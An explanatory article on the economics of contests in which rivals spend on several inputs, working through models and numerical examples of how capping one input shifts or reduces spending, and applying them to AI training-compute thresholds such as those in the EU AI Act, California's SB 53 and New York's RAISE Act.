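# Capping one input in multi-activity contests, and the shift to uncapped inputs

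## What does it mean to cap one input of a contest?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Election campaigns, lawsuits, patent races, lobbying, wars and sports leagues are all contests. Rivals usually spend on several inputs at once, and rules often limit only one. A league may cap players' wages but not spending on coaching or stadiums, and a treaty may limit battleships but not cruisers. Since 2023, lawmakers have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) based on one input, the computing power used to train a model, and some researchers now want hard limits on computing power.

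People in a market trade things they already own, whereas in a contest, as Corchón explains in *The theory of contests*, they fight over who will own them. This difference matters for any limit because one rival's gain in the odds is another's loss, so much of the spending cancels out.

### A prize of 100

To work out how much rivals will spend, economists use a contest success function, the formula that turns all competitors' efforts into each one's probability of winning. The simplest goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. If two rivals spend x and y, the first wins with probability

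p = x/(x + y).

This works like a raffle, where someone who buys 30 of the 40 tickets has a three in four chance of winning. If the rivals can divide the prize, p can also stand for the first rival's share.

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 to each. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first rival's expected profit is 100·x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the expected winnings by 100·y/(x + y)², so the first rival spends until that gain falls to 1. The second rival faces the same choice, so both spend the same amount. Setting x = y gives 100/(4x) = 1, or x = 25.

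Each rival therefore spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and can expect a profit of 25. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize. Economists call that fraction rent dissipation. If each spent 10 instead, the odds would be the same and each could expect a profit of 40. But neither would keep spending 10, because either could raise their expected profit to about 47 by spending 22 while the other still spent 10. This is why contestants sometimes ask for a limit.

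Corchón's general result is that each of n equal rivals for a prize worth V spends (n − 1)V/n². Four rivals for the same prize of 100 would spend 18.75 each and 75 in total.

Total spending also depends on the contest's discriminatory power and its balance. Discriminatory power is how strongly a difference in effort changes the odds, represented by the exponent r in p = x^r/(x^r + y^r). When r is 0, effort makes no difference and nobody spends anything. When r is 1, the formula is the raffle again, and up to r = 2 each of the two equal rivals spends 25r. Balance is how close the competitors are in overall strength. If one rival has to pay three times as much as the other for every unit of effort, each spends only 18.75, because the weaker rival holds back and the stronger one faces less competition. In this model, anything that brings their strengths closer together raises total spending.

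### Several activities, and how well one replaces another

Most real contestants have more than one way to improve their odds, and a contest in which they do is called a multi-activity contest. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, mention firms that seek government favours by becoming more efficient and lobbying, job seekers who buy expensive suits and network, and athletes who use performance-enhancing drugs. *An Introduction to Contests*, a chapter in a Cambridge textbook, gives the example of sports clubs, which recruit players and build facilities in addition to what their athletes do on the field.

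The results depend on how the activities combine. Arbatskaya and Mialon multiply them, so a firm that does no lobbying has no chance against one that does some of every activity, however efficient the first firm is. Hausken (2016) considers this assumption increasingly unrealistic as the number of activities grows, and adds the activities instead. In that model, a firm can win through efficiency alone or lobbying alone, though it does better with both.

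Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If butter becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to margarine and a baker cuts the ratio of butter to margarine by 30 percent, σ is about 3. A bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame whatever wheels cost, so σ is zero. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. Multiplying efforts, as Arbatskaya and Mialon do, sets σ at exactly 1, while adding them one for one makes it infinite.

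When one input is capped, σ determines how much of the uncapped input is needed to make up for the capped one. Suppose a competitor uses 10 units each of two equally important inputs, and a cap cuts the first to 5. The table uses the standard formula, in which σ is the same for every mix of inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Units of the second input that restore the old strength |
|---|---|
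| Infinite (efforts add) | 15 |
| 2 | 16.7 |
| 1 (efforts multiply) | 20 |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough |

When σ is below 1, the capped input puts a ceiling on what the competitor can achieve, and extra spending on the other input only brings the competitor closer to that ceiling. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. At exactly 1, however, the amount of the other input needed to offset the cap rises quickly as the cap tightens. For example, a cut from 10 units to 1 would take 100 units of the other input to offset.

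The table shows only what a competitor could do. Whether the competitor would benefit depends on how the rivals respond, and Arbatskaya and Mialon's model accounts for those responses.

### Caps, taxes and bans

A cap on one activity sets a maximum for one kind of effort and leaves the rest without a limit. A ban is a cap set at zero. A cap on total spending covers every activity, so contestants have no uncapped activity to turn to, provided the regulator can see and count everything they buy.

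*Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) distinguishes rigid caps, which nobody may exceed, from flexible caps, which contestants may exceed at an extra cost. A flexible cap is close to a tax, which affects contestants' budgets quite differently from a rigid cap. Suppose a regulator wants to cut each rival's effort in the example from 25 units to 12.5. A rigid cap of 12.5 does this and saves each rival 12.5. A tax that doubles the cost of every unit also halves effort, but each rival still pays 25, half of it in tax.

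A cap also has to bind, meaning it must be below what contestants would have chosen without it. A limit of 30 would change nothing in this example. Much of the theory of caps deals with contests like this one, which have only one activity, so contestants can't shift their money to another.

### What goes into a frontier AI model

A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The companies that build such models compete for customers, investment and the lead. Contest theory fits this competition only loosely, because several labs can earn money at once and a second-place model is still useful. But the labs do commit large sums before they know who will be ahead. Six inputs make up most of their effort.

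Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training runs data through the model and adjusts the very large set of numbers that make it up. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to perform 10^26 operations. Training has two stages, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining produces a raw model that has learned the patterns in a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant.

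Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, rather than to train a model for release. Researchers supply the ideas and the code. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that each input limits the usefulness of the other, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is only useful if researchers supply experiments worth running. AI systems now do some of the research, so the supply of research labour no longer depends on hiring alone.

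Together, the two produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a lab reach a given capability with less training compute. Data is the material the model learns from, including text, code and practice problems. Inference compute runs the model after training. Labs need it to serve customers, and they can also use more of it on a single task to get a better answer, which is called inference-time scaling.

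Computing power is the dominant expense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company reported spending $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

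The same chips can often do all of these jobs, so it matters which job a rule limits. A training-compute cap forbids any training run above a stated number of operations. A research-compute cap limits all the computing power a lab uses to make its models more capable, including experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a research-compute cap.

### Why regulators count operations

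Of the six inputs, policy proposals most often single out training compute, mostly for practical reasons. A lab can calculate it easily and can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Outsiders can also check it. Heim and Koessler note that the companies that rent out computing power could verify how much a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that advanced models usually need specialised chips and cost millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The chips are physical, expensive and scarce, so a regulator can trace them, whereas it has no such way to count a lab's good ideas.

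Heim and Koessler also list resistance to circumvention among the advantages, because a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. But their argument assumes a given architecture and training algorithm. They treat better algorithms as a separate process that gradually weakens the link between compute and capability. That was reasonable in 2024 for a threshold meant to flag models for a closer look. For a hard limit, it omits the most important response, because a lab that cannot buy more training compute has a strong incentive to improve its algorithms.

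Regulators also have to choose which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler advised them to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning typically took about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. California lawmakers later chose to count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well.

### The thresholds now in law

The compute thresholds in force trigger duties but don't forbid anyone to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's guidelines also use a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier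 model*).

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act has used the same two tests since it was amended in March 2026, but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, developers will then have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

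The United States has no federal compute threshold for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that such a threshold would burden smaller developers, and put the leading models at roughly 10^27.

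Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a very different picture of the company's own models, disclosing that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited algorithmic improvements for much of the recent gain in capability, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there points out that the company's largest models may still have used more. So a ban this year on training runs above 10^26 operations would not have affected most Claude releases. A lower cap would have constrained them, but Anthropic's engineers could still have spent on experiments, algorithms, data, inference and hiring. Does limiting one input reduce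 the competition, or only shift it to other inputs?

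## Do contestants spend more on the activities left uncapped?

Many people would expect the limit to shift competition to other activities without reducing it. In *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, the legal scholars Issacharoff and Karlan (1999) compare the desire for political power to energy, which reformers cannot destroy and can at most channel into different forms. They therefore expect money that the law keeps out of one part of politics to turn up in another.

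But contestants can also keep the money. If a rule stops a firm from spending 10 on lobbying, the firm will put that 10 into another activity only if that activity is worth more to it than before. This depends mainly on how the cap changes the balance between the rivals and on how easily one activity replaces another.

### Two equal rivals

Arbatskaya and Mialon give an exact answer for two players who compete for a prize worth v to each of them. Each player chooses how much effort to put into every activity, and the efforts multiply to give the player's strength:

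F = x₁^α₁ · x₂^α₂ · …

Here xₖ is the player's effort in activity k. A player who puts 1 percent more effort into activity k becomes αₖ percent stronger, so the exponent αₖ measures how much that activity matters. The odds work as in the raffle, with strength in place of tickets. If the players' strengths are F₁ and F₂, the first wins with probability p₁ = F₁/(F₁ + F₂) and the second with p₂ = 1 − p₁.

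Suppose the first player adds 1 percent to the effort in activity k. That raises the player's chance of winning by αₖ·p₁·p₂ percentage points, and it costs 1 percent of what the player already spends on the activity. The player keeps adding effort until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

spending on activity k = αₖ · v · p₁ · p₂.

The second player faces the same calculation with the same p₁·p₂, so both spend the same amount of money on each activity. This holds even if one of them is far more efficient. The efficient player simply gets more effort for the money. If a unit of effort in activity k costs the first player c₁ₖ and the second player c₂ₖ, the second player's effort is c₁ₖ/c₂ₖ times the first player's. Raising that ratio to the power αₖ gives the second player's relative strength in the activity:

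θₖ = (c₁ₖ/c₂ₖ)^αₖ.

Multiplying the θs of all the activities gives the second player's overall relative strength, Θ, which equals F₂/F₁. The first player's chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + Θ) and the second player's is Θ/(1 + Θ). Putting these into the spending formula gives each player's outlay on activity k:

αₖ · v · Θ/(1 + Θ)².

The fraction at the end is largest, at one quarter, when the players are equally strong (Θ = 1), and it shrinks as the gap in strength grows.

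With a prize of 100 and two activities with exponents of 0.5, equal rivals each spend 0.5 × 100 × 1/4 = 12.5 on each activity, or 25 in all, the same as in the raffle. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 and a rule caps both players at 2 units of the first activity. Both players' strengths now contain the same factor, 2^0.5, which cancels out of the odds. The rivals then compete only through the second activity. Its exponent is unchanged and they are still equally matched, so each still spends 12.5 on it and keeps the 10.5 saved on the first activity.

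Each unit of effort in the second activity improves a player's odds by exactly as much as it did before the cap. The unit adds less to the player's strength, because there is less of the first activity for it to multiply, but the cap has weakened the rival in the same proportion.

### When one rival is stronger

When the rivals differ, a cap can change Θ. If it holds both players to the same low level of one activity, that activity's θ drops out of the product, and the θs of the other activities determine the odds. The exponents of those other activities and the value of the prize stay the same, so spending on the other activities rises if the new Θ is closer to equality than the old one, and falls if it is further away. Arbatskaya and Mialon's general result is that restricting an activity increases total effort in the others if and only if the restriction balances the contest.

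Suppose a unit of effort in either activity costs the first player 1 and the second player 4. Each θ is (1/4)^0.5 = 0.5, and Θ is 0.25. Each player spends 0.5 × 100 × 0.25/1.25² = 8.0 on each activity, and the first player wins 80 percent of the time. If a cap removes one activity from the contest, Θ rises to 0.5 and each player's spending on the other activity rises to 0.5 × 100 × 0.5/1.5² = 11.1. The weaker player has more reason to try because its chance of winning is better, and the stronger player has to respond.

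The result reverses if each player has the fourfold advantage in a different activity. The two θs are then 0.5 and 2, which multiply to 1, so the contest is even and each player spends 12.5 on each activity. Removing one activity leaves one player with an overall advantage, and each player's spending on the remaining activity falls to 11.1.

A cap that hurts the favourite can still reduce spending on the uncapped activity if it gives the other player a better chance of winning than the favourite had. Suppose the first player has a ninefold cost advantage in the capped activity and the second player has a fourfold advantage in the other. Before the cap, the first player has a 60 percent chance of winning. After it, the second player has a chance of about 67 percent, so the contest is more lopsided and spending on the uncapped activity falls.

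| Cost advantages | First player's chance before the cap | First player's chance after | Spending per player on the uncapped activity before | Spending per player after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| First player: fourfold in both activities | 80% | 67% | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| First player: fourfold in the capped activity; second player: fourfold in the other | 50% | 33% | 12.5 | 11.1 |
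| First player: ninefold in the capped activity; second player: fourfold in the other | 60% | 33% | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Whether a shift is welcome depends on the activity that receives the effort. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's example, firms compete for government favours through lobbying and efficiency. If the more efficient firms are also somewhat better at lobbying, a limit on lobbying narrows the gap between firms and makes all of them work harder on efficiency, which most people would count as a benefit. If the less efficient firms are the better lobbyists, lobbying may be what keeps them competitive, and restricting it can reduce every firm's effort to become efficient.

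Their cap binds both players. Many real limits bind only the leader, and these can shift spending too. In the example with a fourfold advantage in both activities, the stronger player starts with 8 units of the capped activity and the weaker player with 2, because they spend the same amount at different prices. A cap of 4 units therefore restrains only the stronger player. With that player held at 4 units, the same equations give spending of 10.2 per player on the uncapped activity, up from 8.0. The weaker player's spending on the capped activity also rises from 8.0 to 10.2, which still leaves that player below the cap. So a limit that restrains only the leader can lead the followers to spend more on every activity, including the one the regulator wanted to reduce.

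### How easily one activity replaces another

The model's result of "no change" for equal rivals follows from an assumption about how efforts combine. Arbatskaya and Mialon assume that the odds stay the same if both players change their effort in one activity by the same proportion. They point out that the odds then don't depend on whether effort is measured in hours or minutes. Together with their other assumptions, this assumption implies that the efforts must be multiplied together, so σ must be 1.

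The following calculation, which is new and not taken from their paper, lets σ vary. Two equal rivals again compete for a prize of 100, and a unit of either activity costs 1. Call the effort in the uncapped activity x and the effort in the capped activity y. The standard constant-elasticity formula for a player's strength is

F = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With this formula, 1 percent more of x makes a player s percent stronger, where

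s = x^ρ/(x^ρ + y^ρ).

This s is the uncapped activity's share of influence, and it takes the place of the exponent αₖ in the earlier formula. Equal rivals have p₁·p₂ = 1/4, so each spends

x = (v/4) · s = 25s.

Without a cap, x and y are equal, s is one half, and each player spends 12.5 on each activity, whatever the value of σ. A cap then limits y to 2.

If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and x = 25√x/(√x + √2). This simplifies to x + √2·√x = 25, so √x is about 4.34 and x is about 18.9.

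If σ = 1, as in Arbatskaya and Mialon, the share stays at one half no matter how much of each activity the players use, so x stays at 12.5.

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the share is 2/(x + 2). That gives x(x + 2) = 50, so x is √51 − 1, or about 6.1.

Depending on σ, the same cap on the same contest therefore raises spending on the uncapped activity by half, leaves it unchanged, or cuts it by half. When σ is 2, about 60 percent of the money kept out of the capped activity moves to the uncapped one. When σ is 0.5, players cut back on both, because with one activity capped, spending more on the other does little to improve their odds.

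| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Spending on the uncapped activity with a cap of 6.25 | With a cap of 2 | As the cap approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (efforts add) | 18.8 | 23.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 18.9 | 25 |
| 1 (efforts multiply) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 0 |

The last column shows that the multiplied case applies only when σ is exactly 1. A tight enough cap moves nearly all spending to the uncapped activity if σ is above 1, but drives spending on both activities towards zero if σ is below 1. A small error in estimating σ matters little for a mild cap, but if the true value is near 1, it can reverse the prediction for a severe one.

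At σ = 1, neither player tries to make up for the effort lost to the cap, because the rival faces the same cap, so neither is at a disadvantage.

All of these effects go in the same direction when there are more than two equal rivals. With n rivals, (n − 1)v/n² replaces v/4, and the share of influence works as before.

When players differ in strength, a cap can change their spending on the uncapped activity by different amounts. In the earlier example, one player has a fourfold cost advantage in both activities. If both players are capped at 1 unit of one activity and σ = 1, each raises spending on the other activity from 8.0 to 11.1, as before. At σ = 2, the stronger player's spending rises to 14.4 and the weaker player's to 11.4. At σ = 0.5, the stronger player cuts back to 4.5, while the weaker player spends slightly more than before, 8.1. The bottleneck discourages both players from spending,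 but the weaker player's chance of winning rises from 20 to 45 percent, which encourages that player to spend more, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A regulator who monitored only the stronger player would see a large fall in spending and miss that the weaker player had not cut back.

Researchers have tried to measure σ for some of the inputs to AI, and their estimates fall on both sides of 1.

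### When the budget is fixed

These results all assume that contestants can keep what they do not spend, but some cannot. A government department may lose whatever remains at the end of the financial year, and an army gains nothing by leaving soldiers idle during a decisive battle. Game theorists study such cases with the Colonel Blotto game, in which each of two commanders divides a fixed force among several battlefields and troops held back are worth nothing.

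Contestants with a fixed budget shift money barred from one activity to another whatever σ is, provided that a little more of the other activity still helps at all. If each of the equal rivals has 25 to spend and leftover money is worthless to them, a cap of 2 on the first activity leads each to spend 23 on the second. At σ = 0.5, rivals who could keep their money would spend only 6.1 on the second activity. The other 16.9 buys very little strength, but they have no better use for it.

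A shortage of cash can have the same effect even when contestants value the money they keep. Suppose σ is 1 and the prize is worth 400, so that each player would like to spend 50 on each of two activities but can raise only 40 in total. Each player then spends 20 on each activity. If a rule caps spending on the first activity at 5, each player has 35 left for the second and spends all of it, because 35 is still less than the 50 they would like to spend. Spending on the uncapped activity rises from 20 to 35, even though the rivals are equal and the efforts multiply.

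The hydraulic view of campaign money, in which Issacharoff and Karlan compare money to energy, fits money that a campaign has already raised better than money that donors still hold. A campaign committee has little use for money after election day, so its budget behaves much like a fixed one, but its donors can keep their money or give it to something other than politics.

An AI lab is probably somewhere in between. Chips it has already bought, or rented on a long contract, resemble a fixed budget, because idle chips earn nothing. If a rule shortened the lab's training runs, it could use those chips for experiments or for serving customers the next day, unless renting them out earned more. Over several years the lab can order fewer chips, so σ matters again.

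### Efforts that add up or reinforce each other

Other economists have combined the activities differently, and their results show which conclusions survive a change of model.

Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, assumes that efforts add, with diminishing returns to every activity except one, in which each extra unit of effort adds as much strength as the last. As long as players use this activity, they use each of the others only up to the point where another unit of strength would cost more there than it does here.

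For example, suppose the constant-returns activity adds 1 to a player's strength per unit of effort, and a second activity adds 5 times the square root of the effort. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 then each spend 12.5 on the first activity and 6.25 on the second. If a rule bans the second activity, spending on the first doubles to 25. This increase is twice the spending that the ban removed, because the second activity added an average of 2 to strength per unit of effort and the first adds only 1. If the rule bans the first activity instead, spending on the second doubles to 12.5. Either ban raises spending on the remaining activity, as expected when one kind of effort can substitute for the other.

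In Hausken's solution with three or more activities, banning one that has diminishing returns raises spending only on the constant-returns activity. Spending on each of the other diminishing-returns activities stays the same because it does not depend on how many others are available. A regulator looking for the displaced spending would therefore do best to look at the activity that contestants can most easily expand without diminishing returns.

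In the same model, a rule that restricts only one player can leave the rival's behavior unchanged. If a player loses access to one activity but still uses the one with constant returns, that player makes up the lost strength by spending more on that one. The restricted player ends up worse off, but the rival faces an opponent as strong as before and has no reason to change anything.

Epstein and Hefeker (2003), in *Lobbying contests with alternative instruments*, find that when interest groups can use a second instrument to reinforce the first, the player with the higher stake gains strength. Hausken reports that when both players in their model use the second instrument, they invest less in the first. This fits Arbatskaya and Mialon's rule. Valuing the prize four times as much has the same effect on the odds as having a quarter of the cost for every kind of effort, so the player with the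 higher stake is stronger in both instruments. The second instrument makes the contest more lopsided, and removing it would make the contest closer and shift effort back to the first.

The answer also depends on how the contest picks a winner. In Konrad's *Tournaments and Multiple Productive Inputs* (2005), contestants combine ordinary effort, such as time spent studying, with drugs that improve memory. Each input makes the other more productive, and banning the drugs either lowers ordinary effort or leaves it unchanged. Efforts also make each other more productive in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, where they are multiplied together. Yet equal rivals in that model do not cut back on the uncapped activity.

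The two results differ because Konrad's contestants win by having the highest output after luck is added or subtracted, so the size of the gap between them matters. Suppose a ban halves everybody's output, so that a contestant who used to produce 110 against a rival's 100 now produces 55 against 50. The odds in a raffle stay the same, but in Konrad's tournament the lead shrinks from 10 to 5 while the effect of luck is unchanged, so working harder than the rival raises the chance of winning by less. In contests where absolute leads count, a cap on a complementary input therefore has a stronger tendency to reduce the other effort than the raffle formula implies.

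Lagerlöf (2017), in *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests*, includes spending that contestants pay for only if they win, which the other models leave out. A city that bids for the Olympic Games pays for its campaign whether or not it wins, but it pays for the stadiums it promises only if it gets the Games. If a city has a one in four chance of winning, a promise that costs 100 to keep has an expected cost of 25. When more cities enter, each city's chance falls, so promises become cheaper compared with campaigning.

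Lagerlöf shows that the effect of adding equal contestants depends on σ. If σ is 1 or more, each contestant always promises more and spends less up front. If σ is low enough, promises and up-front spending move in the same direction. With a prize of 100 and equal weight on the two kinds of spending, his formulas imply that going from two contestants to four at σ = 2 raises each one's promises from 25 to 37.5 and cuts up-front spending from 6.3 to 2.3. At σ = 0.1, the same change lowers promises from 14.9 to 14.3 and up-front spending from 13.9 to 12.5.

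He studies a change in relative cost rather than a cap, but in both cases contestants move from one kind of spending to another only when the second is a good enough substitute. His model also suggests that a limit on what contestants pay during a contest might lead them to promise more to whoever decides it. This shift could go unnoticed because accounts of current spending would not include those promises until somebody had won.

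### New entrants, changing prizes and early leads

Arbatskaya and Mialon's rule about balance applies only to contests between two players. With three or more unequal rivals, a cap can bring the leader closer to the second while pushing the third further behind, so no single number such as Θ can measure whether the contest has become more balanced. Their formulas also hold only if the exponents add up to no more than 2. Above that, the contest is so sensitive to small differences in effort that no steady level of spending exists, and players have to randomise.

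A cap can also change the number of contestants. In Konrad's tournament, banning an input makes taking part cheaper, so at least as many people enter as before. In the multiplied model, this effect can raise total spending on the uncapped activity even when no individual contestant spends more. Suppose a contest has a prize of 100, an entry cost of 20 and two equally important activities. Two equal rivals each expect a profit of 25 before the entry cost, so both enter. A third stays out because entering would reduce everyone's profit before the entry cost to 11.1. A cap that nearly eliminates one activity raises that three-way profit to 22.2, so the third now enters. Each contestant then spends 11.1 on the uncapped activity, down from 12.5, but their total spending on it rises from 25 to 33.3.

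Most of these models also fix the size of the prize, and in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, spending is proportional to it. If limits on training made every lab's models less useful and shrank the market for them by a fifth, spending on every other activity would also fall by a fifth, as long as the labs stayed equally matched and σ was 1. Spending could rise instead if a cap made customers or investors more confident in the industry. To predict where the money will go, a regulator therefore has to consider whether the capped activity mostly decides who gets the prize or also helps to create it.

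Finally, the players in these models choose all their efforts at once, without seeing what the others do. But competitors often commit to slow investments first and make quicker decisions after seeing their rivals' progress. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Dynamic Multiactivity Contests*, find that contestants who can observe each other's early efforts always spend less in total than contestants who cannot. An early lead makes the later stage lopsided, which discourages effort on both sides. If a cap on the early activity prevents such a lead, the later stage stays close, and rivals have more reason to spend heavily on the activities left uncapped.

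## Does the cap save money, and will contestants keep to it?

A cap can raise spending on other activities and still reduce total spending. In the earlier example where one player has a fourfold cost advantage in both activities, removing one activity raises each player's spending on the other from 8.0 to 11.1 but lowers their combined spending from 32 to 22.2.

### Discriminatory power against balance

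Adding up both players' outlays on every activity gives Arbatskaya and Mialon's formula for rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the rivals spend:

D = 2αΘ/(1 + Θ)².

Here Θ is again the second player's overall relative strength, and α is the sum of the exponents of all the activities. The sum α measures the discriminatory power of the whole contest, because a player who puts 1 percent more effort into every activity becomes α percent stronger.

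Removing an activity always lowers α, which reduces spending. But it can also change Θ, which increases spending if the contest becomes more balanced. In the example, α falls from 1 to 0.5, which would halve total spending from 32 to 16 if Θ stayed at 0.25. But Θ rises to 0.5, so spending falls only to 22.2.

A cap can raise total spending when the favourite's lead in the capped activity is very large, because the effect of balance can then outweigh that of discriminatory power. Suppose the favourite has a 25-fold cost advantage in the capped activity and a fourfold advantage in the other. Before the cap, the weaker player has only a 9 percent chance of winning, so neither player tries very hard and they spend 16.5 in total. The cap raises that chance to 33 percent, which gives the weaker player more reason to compete, and total spending rises to 22.2.

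To find the dividing line, let θ be the second player's relative strength in the capped activity, and let Θ and α′ now cover only the remaining activities. The restriction lowers total spending if and only if

α · Θθ/(1 + Θθ)² > α′ · Θ/(1 + Θ)².

This holds as long as neither player is far ahead in the capped activity. If the favourite has a fourfold advantage in the other activity, they would need about a 12-fold advantage in the capped one before a cap raised total spending. By a simpler test from Arbatskaya and Mialon, a restriction always saves money if θ lies between α′/α and α/α′, whatever the balance in the remaining activities. In a contest with two activities whose exponents are both 0.5, this condition is met when the cost advantage is less than fourfold in either direction.

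Between equal rivals, D is α/2, so removing an activity cuts spending by that activity's share of the exponents. In a contest with five equally important activities, banning one saves a fifth of the money.

### When a ban saves less than a cap

When efforts across activities multiply together and the contestants are equal, a tighter cap always saves more. It may not if the activities are good substitutes. The table adds each player's spending on the capped activity to the earlier calculation for two equal rivals and a prize of 100.

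| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Total outlay per player without a cap | With a cap of 6.25 | With a cap of 2 | As the cap approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (efforts add) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 25 |
| 1 (efforts multiply) | 25 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 0 |

When σ is 2, a cap of 2 saves each player about 4, but a ban saves nothing. Under the ban, a player's strength depends only on the remaining activity, so 1 percent more effort there makes the player 1 percent stronger. Without a cap, 1 percent more effort in both activities had the same effect. The contest therefore rewards spending as much as it did before, and each player again spends 25.

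Under a cap of 2, part of each player's strength comes from the 2 capped units, which neither player can increase. Spending 1 percent more on the other activity therefore makes a player only about 0.75 percent stronger. Each player spends about three quarters of 25, or 18.9, on that activity, and the capped units bring the total to 20.9. As the cap tightens further, the fixed part of each player's strength shrinks and the incentive to spend rises again. Total outlay is lowest, at about 20.7, with a cap of roughly 3.

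In the main solution of Hausken's model, which adds efforts together, rent dissipation falls as players gain access to more activities, so a ban can even make a contest more expensive. In the earlier example of his model, banning the activity with diminishing returns raises each player's total outlay from 18.75 to 25.

Both players aim for the same total strength with or without the ban, and the banned activity had supplied half of it more cheaply than the remaining one can. Banning the constant-returns activity instead cuts each player's spending to 12.5, because the remaining activity becomes less effective as they expand it. In this model, a regulator who wants to save contestants money should restrict the activity they can expand most easily, rather than those that soon run into diminishing returns.

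### Who would agree to a cap?

Equally matched contestants gain from a cap whenever it lowers their total spending, because their odds of winning stay the same. If a contestant's efforts in different activities are multiplied together, capping one activity near zero raises each contestant's expected profit from 25 to 37.5.

With unequal rivals, the player who is stronger in the capped activity may earn less under the cap. In the example where one player has a fourfold advantage in both activities, the stronger player saves 4.9 in spending, but its chance of winning falls from 80 to 67 percent. Its expected profit drops from 64 to 55.6, while the weaker player's rises from 4 to 22.2. Their combined profit rises by nearly 10, so the weaker player could pay the stronger one 10 to accept the cap, and both would be better off than without it.

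Without such a payment, both players gain only if they are fairly close in the capped activity. If they are equal in the other activity, the limit is a cost advantage of about 2.5-fold, according to Arbatskaya and Mialon's formulas. If one player is four times as efficient in the other activity, that player accepts a ban only if its advantage in the banned activity is less than about 2.1-fold. The weaker player accepts a ban unless its own advantage in the banned activity is more than about 3.2-fold. These limits are much narrower than those for saving money overall, so one player would still oppose many caps that would reduce total spending.

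Arbatskaya and Mialon apply this to lobbying. Firms are unlikely to agree on a limit if some of them are much better at lobbying than others, and the officials who receive the money have little reason to impose one. They conclude that an efficient restriction may have to come from the courts.

### The temptation to cheat

Even when both players want a cap, each may do better by secretly exceeding it. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that a player gains from going over the cap if its cost per unit of the capped activity is below

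v · (α_K/cap) · Θ/(1 + Θ)²,

where α_K is the exponent of the capped activity and Θ again covers only the remaining ones. This expression is the value of the first extra unit of effort, when the rival keeps to the agreement.

For equal rivals with a prize of 100, an exponent of 0.5 and a cap of 2, the marginal gain in expected winnings at the cap is 100 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 per unit of effort. A unit of effort costs 1, so a small increase above the cap raises expected winnings by more than six times its cost.

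Tighter caps are more tempting to break because the odds depend on proportions, and an extra unit is a larger proportional increase when the cap is low. It adds 10 percent to a player's effort when the cap is 10 and 50 percent when the cap is 2. The extra unit is worth 1.25 at a cap of 10 and 12.5 at a cap of 1. Its value falls to 1, the cost of the unit, only at a cap of 12.5, which is the amount the players would choose without a cap. Equally matched players therefore gain from breaking any cap that binds.

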